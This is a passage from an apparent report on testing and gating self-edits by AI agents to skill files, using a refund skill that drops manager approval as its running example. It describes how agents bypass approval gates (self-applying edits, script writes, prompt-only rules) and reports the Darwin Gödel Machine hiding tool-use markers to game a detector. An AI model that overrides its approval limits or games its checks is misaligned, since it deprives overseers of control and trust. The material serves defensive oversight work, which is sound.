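An edit to a skill's description can also draw requests away from other skills, as in the earlier example of the complaints skill. Even a change of style may be enough. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that just lengthening a tool's description or changing its tone made models use the tool more often.

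The same text can also help one model and harm another. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen-3.5-4B developed skills for spreadsheet tasks that raised its own score from 14.6% to 21.1%. When the more capable Gemini-3.5-Flash was given those skills, its score fell from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skills contained workarounds that helped the small model avoid problems, such as writing Python commands on a single line, but these stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts. The skills also added checks that used up Gemini's limited number of steps. Yet the small model's mathematics skills raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%. Either result would have been hard to predict without running the test.

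### How sensitive models are to wording

Earlier studies found that a model's score could swing widely when researchers reworded the questions. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this variation came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the instructions for each. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% under a rigid scoring method. When a second model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

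Individual answers were less stable than the averages. People checked the answers to 300 of the questions, and for 27% of those questions, at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the answer was right. These changes mostly cancelled out in the averages, which is fine for ranking models but less reassuring for an operator who cares about one particular case, such as the $150 refund.

Sensitivity also seems to decline as models improve. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open models and found that larger models and those with additional training on example answers were less sensitive to small changes in prompts. Including worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. However, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which even strong open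 models did much worse with their least favourable wording, and it was often impossible to predict which wording that would be.

All of this research concerns changes of wording that keep the meaning, but the Claude Code edit gave the model a new rule. A model that isn't affected by phrasing can still do worse under a bad rule, and a model that follows instructions closely may do worse because it follows the bad rule closely.

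But even new content often has little effect. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on real programming tasks with and without the projects' AGENTS.md files, which ran from 248 to 1,236 words. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Neither difference is meaningful. Most of the failures Khatri inspected came from programming errors that no fact in the file would have prevented. The study had only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, so it couldn't have detected a 3% drop. Still, it suggests that an operator can't judge an edit by its length, since two sentences may do harm even when a whole file has no measurable effect.

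### Running the agent with and without the edit

The basic test runs the same tasks with the old text and the new text, keeping everything else in the release set unchanged. Each run should start in a fresh session, because an agent that remembers the previous run may repeat its answer. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that does this for skills. It gives every run its own agent and a clean context window, then has another agent compare the outputs without knowing which version produced them. It can also compare runs with and without a skill. If the model now passes without a skill that was meant to teach it a technique, the operator can probably delete the skill.

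A test can't detect harm from an edit on tasks the old version always fails, or improvement on tasks it always passes. *Skill Roulette* (2026), which measures how often coding agents use a skill, therefore tests wording changes on cases where the agent used the skill about half the time. Testers have to choose these cases separately for each agent. In Khatri's study, six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted had mixed results for one agent and uniform results for the other.

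Testers should record how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. In one of Khatri's projects, a file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per run, compared with 3.67 without it, and finished sooner, but there were so few tasks that these differences could be chance. For the refund agent, it would be useful to record whether it asked a manager as well as whether the customer got the money.

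Edits to a description need tests of their own. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* suggests about 20 requests, half of which should load the skill and half of which shouldn't. The best examples in the second half are near misses. A question about the weather shows nothing about a refund skill, whereas these requests might:

- "When will the refund you promised me arrive?"
- "Can I swap this kettle for the blue one?"
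- "Do you give refunds on sale items?"

The test should run with the other skills installed, since they compete for the same requests. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) did this in a study of skills in commercial use, replacing one description at a time and leaving the rest unchanged.

Agent Skills proposes running each request three times and passing a near miss if the skill loads in fewer than half of the runs. That is lenient, because a skill that wrongly loads 30% of the time would still pass 78% of the time. For a skill that can pay out money, it would be better to run each near miss 20 times and investigate any load at all.

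### How many runs a test needs

An agent can get very different results from the same instructions. In one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on 500 software repairs, using three models, two agent programs and ten runs of each configuration, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of each configuration's ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. A 3-point drop from one run to another could therefore easily be noise, even with 500 tasks.

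Single runs are still common. NVIDIA publishes results from testing its skills with and without the skill loaded. Of the skills with results, 85% had one attempt per test. One attempt may be enough for an average over a large catalogue, but it is weak evidence about any one skill.

Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which means that a harmless edit has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference, and 80% power, which means that the test detects a real drop of this size 80% of the time. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is

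n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

With p<sub>1</sub> = 0.80 and p<sub>2</sub> = 0.77, this comes to about 2,900 tasks per version. The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

Running both versions on the same tasks is much cheaper, because tasks on which they agree cancel out. Let b be the share of tasks that the edit breaks and c the share that it fixes. Then

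n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)<sup>2</sup>)]<sup>2</sup> / (b − c)<sup>2</sup>

If an edit breaks 5% of tasks and fixes 2%, running about 610 tasks once on each version is enough to detect the net drop of 3 percentage points. A suite of 200 tasks would miss the drop nearly two times in three. This may explain how weeks of testing can find no regressions.

The figure of 610 holds only if the two versions rarely disagree by chance. One of the stronger agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 76% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49% all five times, so it had mixed results on over a quarter of the tasks. If 9% of tasks go from pass to fail between versions and 6% go from fail to pass, the net drop is still 3 points, but the test needs about 1,300 pairs. Running each task several times and comparing averages reduces this noise.

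Repeats can't replace a varied set of tasks, however. Khatri estimated that detecting a 10-point effect takes 120 to 200 tasks. With 17 tasks, even ten runs of each would detect a 15-point effect only 58% of the time. Repeats show more precisely how the agent does on those 17 tasks, but customers will bring different ones. When an operator has only one task to study, a graded score can help. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran a single task 52 times for each pairing it tested and scored the quality of the finished product on a continuous scale rather than as a pass or fail.

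Safeguards are much easier to test than general quality. The rewritten refund skill changes "always ask a manager" to "never ask", and a single $150 request reveals the change. Confirming that a safeguard is nearly perfect takes many more runs. If the agent asks a manager in all 60 test runs, its true failure rate could still be close to 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. With 120 large refunds in 30 days, that would be about six unapproved payments, or $900 at $150 each.

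### FinSkillOps and its three conditions

An agent that edits itself often needs an automatic rule for accepting edits. Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FINSKILLOPS*, describe one for a system that answers questions about the financial reports companies file with the SEC, the US securities regulator. The system groups its mistakes by cause, such as using figures from the wrong year, and drafts a skill for any cause that recurs often enough. The system accepts a skill only if it meets three conditions:

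1. The share of correct answers rises on questions with the kind of error the skill is meant to fix.
2. No answer in a protected set changes from correct to anything less.
3. The skill never activates on a set of control questions outside its scope.

Over 12 rounds, the system accepted six of 33 proposed skills. Five of the others failed on the protected set, causing seven regressions in total. One of these split complex questions into parts. It helped on the questions it was written for, but it also split simple questions and misdirected the search for evidence. Another limited the system to one row of a table, which caused errors on questions that needed a total across several rows.

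The share of wrong or incomplete answers on a separate set of 200 questions fell from 20.0% to 12.5%. Some of that improvement may have other causes, since the researchers also changed how the system diagnoses errors and chooses skills during the study. Another experiment, which compared results with and without the protected set, is better evidence about the rule. Without the protected set, accepted skills raised accuracy on their target questions by an average of 78 percentage points instead of 62. But they caused three regressions, and the overall score was 4.32 out of 5 instead of 4.55. On two public benchmarks, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

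The third condition let at least one problem through. A skill for calculations passed its control questions but later activated on simple comparisons between two years, which the team discovered only by monitoring the system in use. An expert was also meant to review risky skills, but Ma, Tai and colleagues had no expert available, so the system passed every skill at that step.

This rule would stop the refund edit if the protected set contained a request for $150 and the correct answer was to ask a manager. The edit would probably also fail the first condition, because asking a manager wasn't an error. But if the company had counted every delay to a customer as an error, the edit would look like a repair.

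### The cost of allowing no regressions

A rule that allows no regressions also rejects harmless edits. Suppose a protected set has 100 cases, and the agent fails each of them at random 0.5% of the time. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or 39%, so the rule would reject about two in five edits that change nothing. With 300 cases, it would reject 78% of them.

Rerunning the failed cases prevents most rejections of harmless edits. The chance that the same case fails twice by luck is 0.0025%, so with 100 cases a harmless edit would be rejected only about 0.25% of the time. But the second run also lets more harmful edits through. If an edit makes the agent skip the manager in half of its runs, a single test catches it 50% of the time, while requiring two failures catches it only 25% of the time.

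It makes sense to treat the cases differently. For ordinary quality, such as whether a reply mentions the delivery date, the company could rerun failures and accept an occasional miss. For the approval limit, it could run 20 large refund requests on every edit and let any failure block the edit. An edit that makes the agent skip the manager half the time would then have about a one in a million chance of passing. A good edit will sometimes fail too, and someone will have to find out why.

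### WikiSkill and the best score so far

Tang and colleagues use a simpler rule in WikiSkill. After each round of practice tasks, a model proposes one new skill or one change to an existing skill. The system runs the agent on a separate set of validation tasks and keeps the proposal only if the score beats the previous best. Otherwise it restores the previous skills. It never rolls back its notes on what it tried, so later proposals can avoid repeating rejected ones. On average, it accepted a little over two of every eight proposals.

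The researchers then measured the results on test tasks that had played no part in choosing the skills, and averaged three repetitions of the whole process. For Gemini-3.5-Flash, the results were:

| Benchmark | Validation tasks | Test tasks | Test score without skills | Test score with WikiSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18 | 124 | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Web search | 10 | 85 | 29.4% | 44.7% |
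| Spreadsheets | 40 | 280 | 50.5% | 76.6% |
| Long documents | 24 | 172 | 48.6% | 60.7% |
| Simulated household tasks | 18 | 134 | 85.9% | 85.9% |

These are large gains, and the separate test tasks make them credible. The last row shows a weakness of small validation sets. Gemini solved all 18 validation tasks before it had any skills, so the process stopped immediately, even though it failed 14% of the test tasks.

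Passing validation also didn't guarantee an improvement. With the smallest model, WikiSkill's accepted skills lowered the test score on long documents from 30.2% to 28.5%. The rule is based only on the total score, so it would accept an edit that fixes two tasks and breaks one, even if the broken task were the $150 refund. It also rejects edits that leave the score unchanged, such as a shorter version of a skill that works equally well. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest trying more flexible rules.

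### How repeated selection wears out a test set

When a system picks the version with the best score, it selects partly for ability and partly for luck. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each of ten validation tasks, and a model proposes eight edits that make no difference. If every run is an independent draw, there is an 82% chance that at least one of these edits beats the original score and gets accepted. The best of the nine scores, counting the original, will average 52%, even though the agent still solves 30% of tasks on average. Real tasks are less random, since an agent solves some of them every time, but the bias is always upward.

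People can also introduce this bias by hand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this happens when they look at several runs and report the best one. A team that rewrites a prompt until it passes is doing much the same, even if each rewrite seems reasonable.

Larger test sets reduce the effect of luck, but an editor that sees the failures can still tailor its edits to them. Agent Skills therefore recommends using about 60% of the requests to guide changes and hiding the other 40% from the editor, to be used for choosing between finished versions. Using the hidden requests to make that choice makes them a less independent test, so the guide suggests a final check on five to ten new requests. It also advises against copying words from failed requests into a description.

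Suppose the agent learns that it failed a test in the refund suite with a $150 refund and adds the line "Ask a manager about refunds of $150." It now passes the test but still pays out $260 without asking. The company can prevent this by drawing new amounts for each test, including some just above the limit, such as $101. It can also replace part of the suite every month with requests from recent conversations, after removing customers' details. The old and new versions should both run on the new requests, since a score from last month's suite is no longer comparable.

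## Approval gates and staged promotion into shared use

A test protects customers only if a failing edit stays out of use. An *approval gate* blocks a self-edit until a person or an automatic check accepts it. Until then the edit is a *proposal*, a stored draft that no agent uses yet. OpenClaw's Skill Workshop, which manages the skills its agents write for themselves, had a detailed approval gate until a beta release removed it in October 2026.

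### How Skill Workshop held back an edit

Suppose the support agent had run on OpenClaw in September, with proposals turned on, and had drafted its refund edit. Skill Workshop would have saved the new text as `PROPOSAL.md`, apart from the live `SKILL.md`. Agents load only the live file, so the next large refund would still have needed a manager. According to OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*, drafting and revising never changed a live skill. Only a separate step, called apply, did that. Every proposal was in one of five states:

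| State | How a proposal got there | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | An agent or a person drafted or revised it | Another revision, a test or any state below |
| Applied | An agent or a person put it into use | Agents load the new text |
| Rejected | An agent or a person turned it down | Nothing, but the record remained |
| Quarantined | An agent or a person set it aside, for example for a security review | Nobody could apply it |
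| Stale | The live skill changed while the proposal waited | Someone could draft a new proposal from the current text |

Skill Workshop stored a hash of the live skill's content with each proposal and compared it again when applying the proposal, to detect whether the skill had changed in the meantime. Each proposal held the complete skill, so applying an old one could have overwritten a manager's more recent correction. Anthropic's memory stores offer a similar check, but a proposal may wait for days rather than minutes. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, a decision also covered only the exact revision that the reviewer had read. Otherwise, the agent could change a harmless draft after a manager approved it and before anyone applied it.

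A security scanner checked the text again when the proposal was applied. Critical findings, such as a password in the file, blocked the proposal, while warnings didn't. The scanner in an earlier plug-in had also blocked phrases that told an agent to ignore its instructions or get around tool approvals. By October, text was no longer flagged just for mentioning these things. The line "Refunds over $100 are approved; issue them directly" contains no password or dangerous command, so it would probably have passed both scanners.

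An *evaluator* had a better chance of catching it. Evaluators were plug-ins that received the draft and the complete current skill, and could return "pass", "revise" or "block". The support company could have written one that ran the draft on a $150 request and blocked it if the agent didn't ask a manager. But OpenClaw stopped a proposal only if an evaluator finished and returned "block", so the proposal could still go into use if the evaluator crashed or nobody ran it.

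An operator could also require a person's approval, in which case OpenClaw displayed the skill's name, the proposal's description, the number of supporting files and the size of the text. These details would not have shown that the manager was missing from step 3, so the approver had to open the proposal and read it. If nobody answered in time, the proposal stayed pending.

### From review first to undo

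OpenClaw changed this arrangement several times in about six months:

| When | What happened by default | How to get review before use |
|---|---|---|
| May, experimental plug-in | Nothing until an operator enabled it, then changes waited for approval | Keep the default |
| June, launch | The agent's changes started as proposals | Keep the default, and don't let the agent apply proposals |
| July documentation | Background learning was off, and an agent could apply its own proposals without a prompt | Require approval for apply |
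| Version 2026.8.1 | New installations learned automatically | Choose propose mode and require approval for apply |
| Version 2026.10.4 | Background reviews edited live skills directly | Choose propose mode and require approval for apply |
| Beta of 15 October | Changes applied at once, with undo | None, though an operator could turn background learning off |
| Late November documentation | Changes apply at once, with undo | Choose a new propose mode, for background reviews only |

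In June, OpenClaw justified the review step by saying that a bad skill has a lasting effect. But even then, agents with the right access could apply proposals, which the release notes for 2026.6.1 beta.1 list as a new ability of the agent's skill tool. The notes for version 2026.8.1 call the approval prompts that OpenClaw removed by default "redundant". They also record a switch to automatic learning for new and unconfigured installations, while existing users kept the setting they had chosen.

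A community guide to OpenClaw attributes the October removal to two pull requests (proposed code changes), numbers 161057 and 168577, and lists their effects but gives no reason for them. According to the guide, when operators who had chosen propose mode upgraded and ran OpenClaw's repair command, it changed their setting to "off", not "auto", and exported waiting proposals without installing them. For someone who wanted review, "off" is safer than "auto" because background reviews can't put unreviewed edits into use, although changes that a user asks for still apply at once. But the agent also stops learning in the background, and the operator may not notice.

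A propose mode returns in the late November documentation, again without a stated reason. Each background review that finds a lesson saves a draft of the complete skill with an explanation. OpenClaw shows the draft as a diff against the live skill, and the operator can apply or discard it. The operator can also ask the agent to read all the drafts together and recommend which to keep, and the agent must then ask before saving anything. OpenClaw doesn't announce new drafts, so someone has to remember to check for them. Once 50 drafts are waiting, reviews save nothing more.

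The evaluators were not reinstated. Plug-ins can still observe a skill change, but only after OpenClaw has made it. The support company's $150 test could therefore lead someone to restore the old skill, but it could no longer block the new one before it was used.

### Hermes Agent's write approval

Hermes Agent also lets its agent edit skills freely unless the operator turns on a setting called write approval. Nous Research suggests it for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments and for people who want to see the changes first. With the setting on, Hermes holds back every change the agent makes through its skill tool, including deletions and changes to supporting files, whether the change comes from a conversation or a background review. The operator can list the waiting changes, see a diff of each, and approve or reject them one at a time or all at once.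 Chat apps show only a shortened diff, so the operator has to read a long edit on the command line or in the saved file.

Memory has its own approval setting. If the support company turned on approval only for skills, the agent could still save a note saying that managers always approve refunds.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, tested the skill gate in Hermes by submitting prepared changes. The live skill stayed the same while a change was waiting for approval and after they rejected it. Hermes applied a valid change exactly once they approved it, but when they approved a malformed one, a further check on the file's structure blocked it and kept the current version.

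The preview was less reliable. It failed when a change replaced a whole file, because Hermes tried to display the change as a search-and-replace edit with nothing to search for. It failed in the same way for good and bad files, though approving a good one still applied it. People most need a preview for whole-file rewrites, since the agent may have reworded every step and dropped one. Nous Research may have fixed the preview since the test. Hermes's change ledger also didn't link an edit to its proposal or approval, so it couldn't later show which text the approver had accepted.

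### One agent, then a team, then everyone

An edit that one manager approves for one agent may be wrong for the rest of the company. *Staged promotion* means widening a change's use in steps, with a new decision at each one. Xia and colleagues include such decisions in a reference architecture, a general plan for dividing work among the parts of an agent system, which they based on 36 agent systems and 51 papers. Their plan lets an agent adapt a skill for the current run, but a lasting revision must go back to the part of the system that distributes skills, which accepts or rejects it. They require this because a local fix may suit only one task or carry a new fault to other agents.

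Approval delays matter less when an agent can use new information before it becomes part of a shared skill. If a colleague tells a support agent that the returns warehouse has moved, the agent can use the new address for the rest of that conversation while the revised skill waits for approval.

Suppose an agent at one of the company's eight equally busy branches proposes a change to the refund skill. The stages might look like this:

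| Who uses the edit | Who approves it | What the approver should see | Unapproved refunds in a week if the edit removes the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch's agent | That branch's manager | The diff, the session behind it and a test with a $150 request | 28 |
| A team of three branches | The person responsible for refund policy | The full regression suite and the first branch's large refunds | 84 |
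| All eight branches | The head of operations and someone responsible for security | Results from all three branches, and tests with every model and set of skills in use | 224 |

The branch manager knows whether three approvals in one conversation amounted to a new policy, but can't set that policy for other branches. The later approvers need different evidence because the skill will be used under different conditions. In the WikiSkill experiments, for example, spreadsheet skills that helped a small model cut a stronger model's score by more than half. The same text, with the same hash, should pass through every stage. If the policy team rewrites a step along the way, it should rerun the tests.

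Some agent programs make it easy to keep an agent's learned skills out of shared use until a person promotes them. Since *v2026.9.3*, each OpenClaw agent has had one collection of learned skills that it keeps across workspaces. Other agents can't see them, so a person has to copy a skill to a shared folder to promote it. Hermes teams can publish skills in a GitHub repository that colleagues install from. But Hermes can also read skills from a shared folder, and it edits existing skills wherever it finds them. If the folder is writable, one agent's edit can reach the whole team without a promotion step. Nous Research advises using file permissions to prevent this.

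Few systems require review before an edit spreads. Xia and colleagues compared eight systems in October 2026. Five had a documented way to turn feedback into a reviewed or tested skill change, but only through an optional workflow or a particular configuration. They gave OpenClaw partial credit because its skill changes had validation, version history and undo, but no review before reuse. The other two had no established way to turn feedback into a reviewed or tested change.

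### CNCF's rule for sharing lessons

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes, uses ordinary code review to pass lessons from one agent to others. In one of its repositories, the *Skill Improvement Mandate* requires every agent session to produce both the work and a lesson for future agents, which must be in the same pull request.

CNCF says the rule is meant to make sure that agents write their lessons down at all. It also helps reviewers. If an agent adds the lesson that a certain link format breaks the website, the reviewer can see the broken link and its repair in the same set of changes. If the lesson came in a separate request a week later, the reviewer wouldn't see that evidence alongside it. The support company could do something similar by attaching the three refund conversations to the proposed edit.

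An agent that must produce a lesson every time may invent one. OpenClaw takes the opposite approach, and most of its background reviews change nothing. CNCF does rule out one-off notes, facts that any developer knows and temporary conditions. It also tells agents to correct an existing skill rather than add a second one that contradicts it. Even so, a reviewer concentrating on a code repair may pay little attention to a sentence in a skill file that later agents may follow long after the repair.

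### What a trial on 5% of traffic can show

A company can also limit an edit to a small share of its live work. Suppose the support company uses the rewritten refund skill in 5% of one agent's refund runs. The agent does 280 runs a week, so 14 use the rewritten skill, and about 1.4 of those are for more than $100. If these larger refunds average $150, the edit causes about $210 in unapproved refunds a week, compared with $4,200 if every run used it.

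Fourteen runs are enough to reveal a fault that affects many customers. If an edit spoils one run in five, the trial has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. But the refund edit affects only one run in ten, so the trial has a 23% chance (0.9<sup>14</sup>) of including no large refund and showing no problem.

Even when the trial includes a large refund, nothing appears to go wrong, because the customer gets the money and doesn't complain. If managers refuse one large refund in ten, only one run in a hundred leads to a payment they would have stopped. The chance of at least one such payment in a week of 14 runs is 13% (1 − 0.99<sup>14</sup>). For a 95% chance, the company would need about 300 runs, or 21 weeks.

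A small decline in general quality takes even longer to detect. Suppose the edit lowers the agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. By the standards used earlier, the company would need about 1,600 runs with the new text to detect the drop, even with the other 95% of traffic for comparison. At 14 runs a week, that would take more than two years.

A limited trial should therefore follow testing, not replace it. The company could first disconnect the payment tool and run the new skill on copies of last week's 28 large requests. It would see 28 decisions in an afternoon without paying anyone. During the live trial, the company should check whether the agent asked a manager, rather than wait for complaints.

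### How edits get around a gate

If an agent can apply its own proposals, the approval gate only adds a second step to the edit. The support agent could draft the new line about refunds, apply it in the same conversation, and leave a record that looks like a completed review. In July, OpenClaw allowed this by default for agents in conversation, but its background reviewer could only draft proposals. A company that wants independent review should give approval rights to an account the agent can't use.

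A second way of writing the file can bypass the gate. In OpenClaw 2026.10.4, the setting that required approval applied only to proposals, while automatic background reviews edited skill files directly. An operator who turned on approval but left learning in automatic mode would never have seen those edits. The new propose mode holds back only the changes from background reviews, so an agent can still change a learned skill when someone asks it to in conversation. Blocking the agent's skill tool would prevent this, but background reviews need the same tool, so they would stop producing drafts.

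Xia and colleagues demonstrated this kind of bypass in Deep Agents, an agent program from LangChain. Their rule against changing a protected file stopped the program's file-editing tools, but a script run through the command line overwrote the file. When they required approval for each command, rejecting the command that ran the script kept the file safe.

Some gates exist only as an instruction to the model. OpenClaw's agents were supposed to change learned skills only through the skill tool, but the documentation called this rule "advisory and prompt-enforced" and stated that a hard guard wasn't possible at that point in the program. An agent that misread the instruction, or followed a malicious one from a web page, could write to the file another way. Instead of relying on the instruction, the support company could run the agent under a computer account that can read the skills folder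 but not write to it, and have a separate program install approved edits. Someone should test the gate by asking the agent to make a harmless edit by every available route, and repeat the test after each upgrade.

### Review before use or undo afterwards

Applying changes immediately, with the option to undo them, suits a personal assistant. The person who corrected the agent is usually the one who sees the result, and the correction helps with the next task. One button reverses everything a background review did. With an approval gate, 50 unread drafts would stop further learning, and the agent would keep making mistakes that a short edit could fix.

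But undo depends on someone noticing the change in time. OpenClaw's control page shows what a background review has changed, but the support company's managers might never open it. Notices in other chat apps are off by default, and OpenClaw never sends them to Slack. OpenClaw also keeps only the ten newest saved versions of each skill, so after ten further changes the version the manager approved would be gone.

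The case for review is stronger when strangers can influence the agent or when many people share its skills. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* advised against letting the May plug-in make changes automatically where an agent handled sensitive procedures, worked on untrusted input or shared skills across a broad team. The refund agent pays out money and reads customers' messages, so it already meets the first two conditions before the company shares its skills.

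The value of review also depends on how often bad edits occur. Suppose one proposal in a hundred removes the manager's approval, nobody would otherwise notice for a week, and managers would have refused one large refund in ten. Each bad edit then costs one branch 28 × 0.1 × $150 = $420. That averages $4.20 per proposal, enough for about ten minutes of a manager's time at $25 an hour. If all eight branches receive every edit, the average rises to $33.60, or about 80 minutes. Both figures assume the reviewer catches every bad edit. They may be too low, because customers who discover that nobody checks large refunds may start asking for refunds a manager would have refused.

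## How much people can review, and what they catch

An approval gate stops a bad edit only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. Most research on how well people do this concerns code or the commands that coding agents ask permission to run, so it applies only partly to skills.

### What to check in a skill diff

A reviewer could check the refund edit, whose new line is "Refunds over $100 are approved; issue them directly", like this:

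| What to check | Question for the reviewer | The refund edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wider activation | Will the skill now load for more kinds of request? | No, the description is the same |
| Removed checks | Is every old limit, approval and warning still there? | No, the manager's approval is gone |
| New tools or permissions | Can the agent do anything new, or do anything without asking? | Yes, it can pay out any amount without asking |
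| A general rule from one episode | How many conversations, people and days support the rule? | One conversation with one manager |
| Scripts | Has a script changed, or anything a script downloads? | No, the skill has no scripts |
| Missing evidence | Does the provenance record support this exact wording? | No, it shows three approvals, not a new policy |

The edit fails four of the six checks. It helps to start with the deleted lines, where a reviewer can find the missing approval in a few seconds. Judging the evidence takes longer because the reviewer has to open the session log and read what the manager said. Someone who skips the log could easily assume that "approved" refers to a real decision. If the managers do want a higher limit, the person responsible for refund policy can write one that specifies an amount.

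Reviewers should also ask when a new procedure doesn't apply. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents with and without skills that people had selected. The skills lowered the average score in 13 of 87 tasks, usually because a skill prescribed one heavy procedure without limiting when to use it or offering a simpler alternative.

### Do people choose better skills than agents write?

Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, the selected skills raised the average share of tasks completed from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves. One agent read the task and wrote skills for it without solving the task, and then a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills.

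| Agent program and model | No skills | Agent's own skills | Skills selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none, but bad content is only part of the reason. The researchers inspected 12 runs, chosen for their extreme results, and in ten of them the agent never opened the skills. In another case, the agent spent so long writing a skill that it never finished the task.

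Some of the content was also bad. In a task about a 3D scan, a generated skill listed the units as millimetres. The next agent relied on this and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. The example is debatable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

Practitioners have objected that nobody builds skills this way. An article republished by O'Reilly describes an engineer's argument that writing a skill and using it immediately is closer to asking a model to think harder than to learning from experience. The engineer reported much stronger results with skills from real debugging sessions. *SkillGenBench* (2026) makes the similar point that the benchmark's agents write a skill for a task they have already seen rather than for later, unseen tasks. The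 objection seems right, since the agents discussed here write skills after doing the work. But *ContinualSkillBench* found that agents still struggled to turn experience into reliable general procedures, although skills from earlier tasks helped with some later ones.

The benchmark also doesn't test what happens when a person reviews an agent's drafts. Its human-written skills came from public collections and experts' own work, and the researchers chose them from the top quarter by quality. The gap in the table therefore reflects both expert writing and selection. The O'Reilly article concludes that skills agents write for themselves need human review to produce the expected gains, which may be true, but this experiment can't show it.

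Automatic testing may provide much of the benefit of human involvement. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly improves skills without human authors. On the same benchmark, GPT-6 Luna scored 60.7% with this system's skills, 56.4% with the human-selected skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills an agent wrote without this process.

A system that keeps whatever scores best can end up gaming the score, and reading the changes can expose this. An early example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrote its own code and kept an archive of the agents it produced (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Its developers wanted agents to stop pretending to have used tools, and used special text markers to detect when they did. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that one agent scored highly without solving the problem. The agent's changes included replacing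 the markers with a different format, so the detector had nothing to find.

### Two hours of review a day

Suppose the support company runs 20 agents, and each drafts one proposal a day. At six minutes per proposal, review takes 20 × 6 = 120 minutes a day, or ten hours in a five-day week. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites older figures for programmers, who reported 6.4 hours of code review a week in open-source projects and spent 3.2 hours at Google. One manager at the support company would have to spend about three times as long on review as a Google programmer, on top of their ordinary job.

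Six minutes is also short for a review. Maintainers of the skills benchmark spent at least 30 minutes on each submission that passed the automatic checks, though each submission included a whole task as well as its skills. At 30 minutes each, 20 proposals a day would take ten hours.

If the manager has only one hour a day, ten proposals are left over on the first day and 200 after 20 working days. The company can find more reviewers, apply edits without review and rely on undo, as OpenClaw does by default, or ask the manager to read faster. Reading faster is the easiest to drift into, because the records look the same whether the manager spent one minute or six before approving.

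### A company that doubled its code output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

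Over the whole study, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have done about the same amount of careful review however much code arrived.

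Despite thinner review, the share of pull requests that developers later reverted didn't rise. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a revert requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to one change and decide that undoing it is the best repair. The researchers note that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The share also hides an increase in the number of reverts. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier number, while pull requests rose to about 1.8 times. The researchers also looked for extra bug fixes in the two weeks after a merge and found no sign of them, although they couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files. They treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that thinner review did no harm.

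A flat revert rate would be even less reassuring for skills than for code. Compilers and automated tests reject a lot of bad code before anyone reviews it, and broken software often produces an error message. The rewritten refund skill produces no errors or complaints, so the company could go months without reverting it.

### Agents' pull requests in public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Some projects record few reviews of anything, which may account for part of that figure. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no recorded review. The study's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the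 people's.

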